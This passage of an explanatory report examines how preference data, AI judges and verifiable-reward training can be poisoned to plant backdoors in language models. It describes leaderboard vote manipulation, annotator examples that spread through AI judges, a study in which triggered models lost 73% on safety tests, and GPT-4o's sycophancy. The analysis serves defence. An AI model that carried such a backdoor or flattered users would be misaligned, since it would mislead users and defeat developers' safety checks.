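Both groups ran all their attacks on copies of Chatbot Arena's data and told the site about their findings in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and further bot tests. In a note included in the first group's paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

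These numbers don't carry over directly to reward models, because an attack on a leaderboard is much easier to complete. A leaderboard gives each model one score, and a tiny change can swap two neighbors. A reward model scores individual answers, so shifting all its scores by a similar amount would barely affect the language model trained on it. The attacker has to change which answers win on some subject, and the language model then has to produce those answers. But a leaderboard attack is also easier to notice and undo, since the site can delete the votes and recalculate the ranking in minutes, whereas a developer would have to retrain the model.

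The experience with accounts and rate limits applies to any company that trains on users' votes. Attacking such a company is easier in one way, because the attackers already know which model they are voting on.

### When AI judges replace people

Developers can also ask a language model which answer is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project in which AI judges worked from nearly the same guidelines as human annotators. Each judge saw up to eight comparisons that people had already labeled, with notes on what mattered in them, and then judged a new one. The project used models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba.

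Using AI judges for most labels removes most of the people an attacker could bribe or impersonate, but it lets each remaining human label influence many AI judgments. If people label 1,000 comparisons and AI judges label a million, with eight human examples shown each time, the average human example appears in 8,000 judgments. One false example among eight may not change the judge's answer, though the project did not test this. But a malicious annotator who controlled the examples on one subject might have far more influence than their share of the labels suggests.

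Adding AI judges may protect a pipeline less than adding independent people, because AI judges may share the same weaknesses. *TaP* (2025), which introduces a method for generating preference data, measured agreement between annotators on 300 comparisons. AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Agreement between people and AI judges was around 80% and reached 90% in one case, so much of the AI judges' extra consistency may reflect accuracy. It may also come from shared habits, such as favoring long answers. If so, an attacker who found an answer style that fooled one judge could expect it to fool several, and a majority vote among them would give little protection.

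The fraction of malicious raters also becomes a less useful measure. If one model judges everything and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it, that fraction is 100%. Using judges from different developers avoids this single point of failure, unless those developers trained on the same poisoned data. Developers do sometimes share data, as when Meta used Anthropic's comparisons.

### When a program checks the answers

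When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics, malicious raters have no votes to falsify, but whoever chooses the training problems can still poison them. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor this way, with less than 2% poisoned training data and without changing the checking program. With the trigger present, the models' scores on safety tests fell by an average of 73%, while their performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer.

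The attack works because the poisoned examples make harmful answers earn a high reward and refusals a negative one. A checker can apply its rule correctly and still reward the wrong behavior if an attacker has chosen what the rule applies to. The 2% is a share of the training examples, so it can't be compared directly with 5% of human comparisons. But the attack shows that an automatic checker doesn't make a pipeline safe when outsiders can contribute to the training set.

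Automatic checks also cover only some of what a chatbot does. They cannot decide whether an apology is sincere or a summary is fair, so developers still need people or AI judges for such tasks. Attackers can still target the supervised stage, and Sanderson and colleagues showed that testing one stage alone can miss the danger. A company that moves some of its training to checked answers should therefore look at who can add or edit examples at every stage, including people who never judge responses.

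### No documented attack on a production reward model

No study discussed here documents a malicious rater corrupting the reward model of a deployed product. The researchers poisoned their own copies of datasets and mostly used open models. The closest real case is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to honest votes and reported no malicious ones.

This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A backdoor or a false claim on an obscure subject would leave ordinary test scores unchanged, and outsiders can't inspect a company's preference data. A company that did find a malicious rater might simply dismiss the person. Bai and colleagues mention banning a small number of workers for very low-quality data, but don't say whether those workers were careless or hostile.
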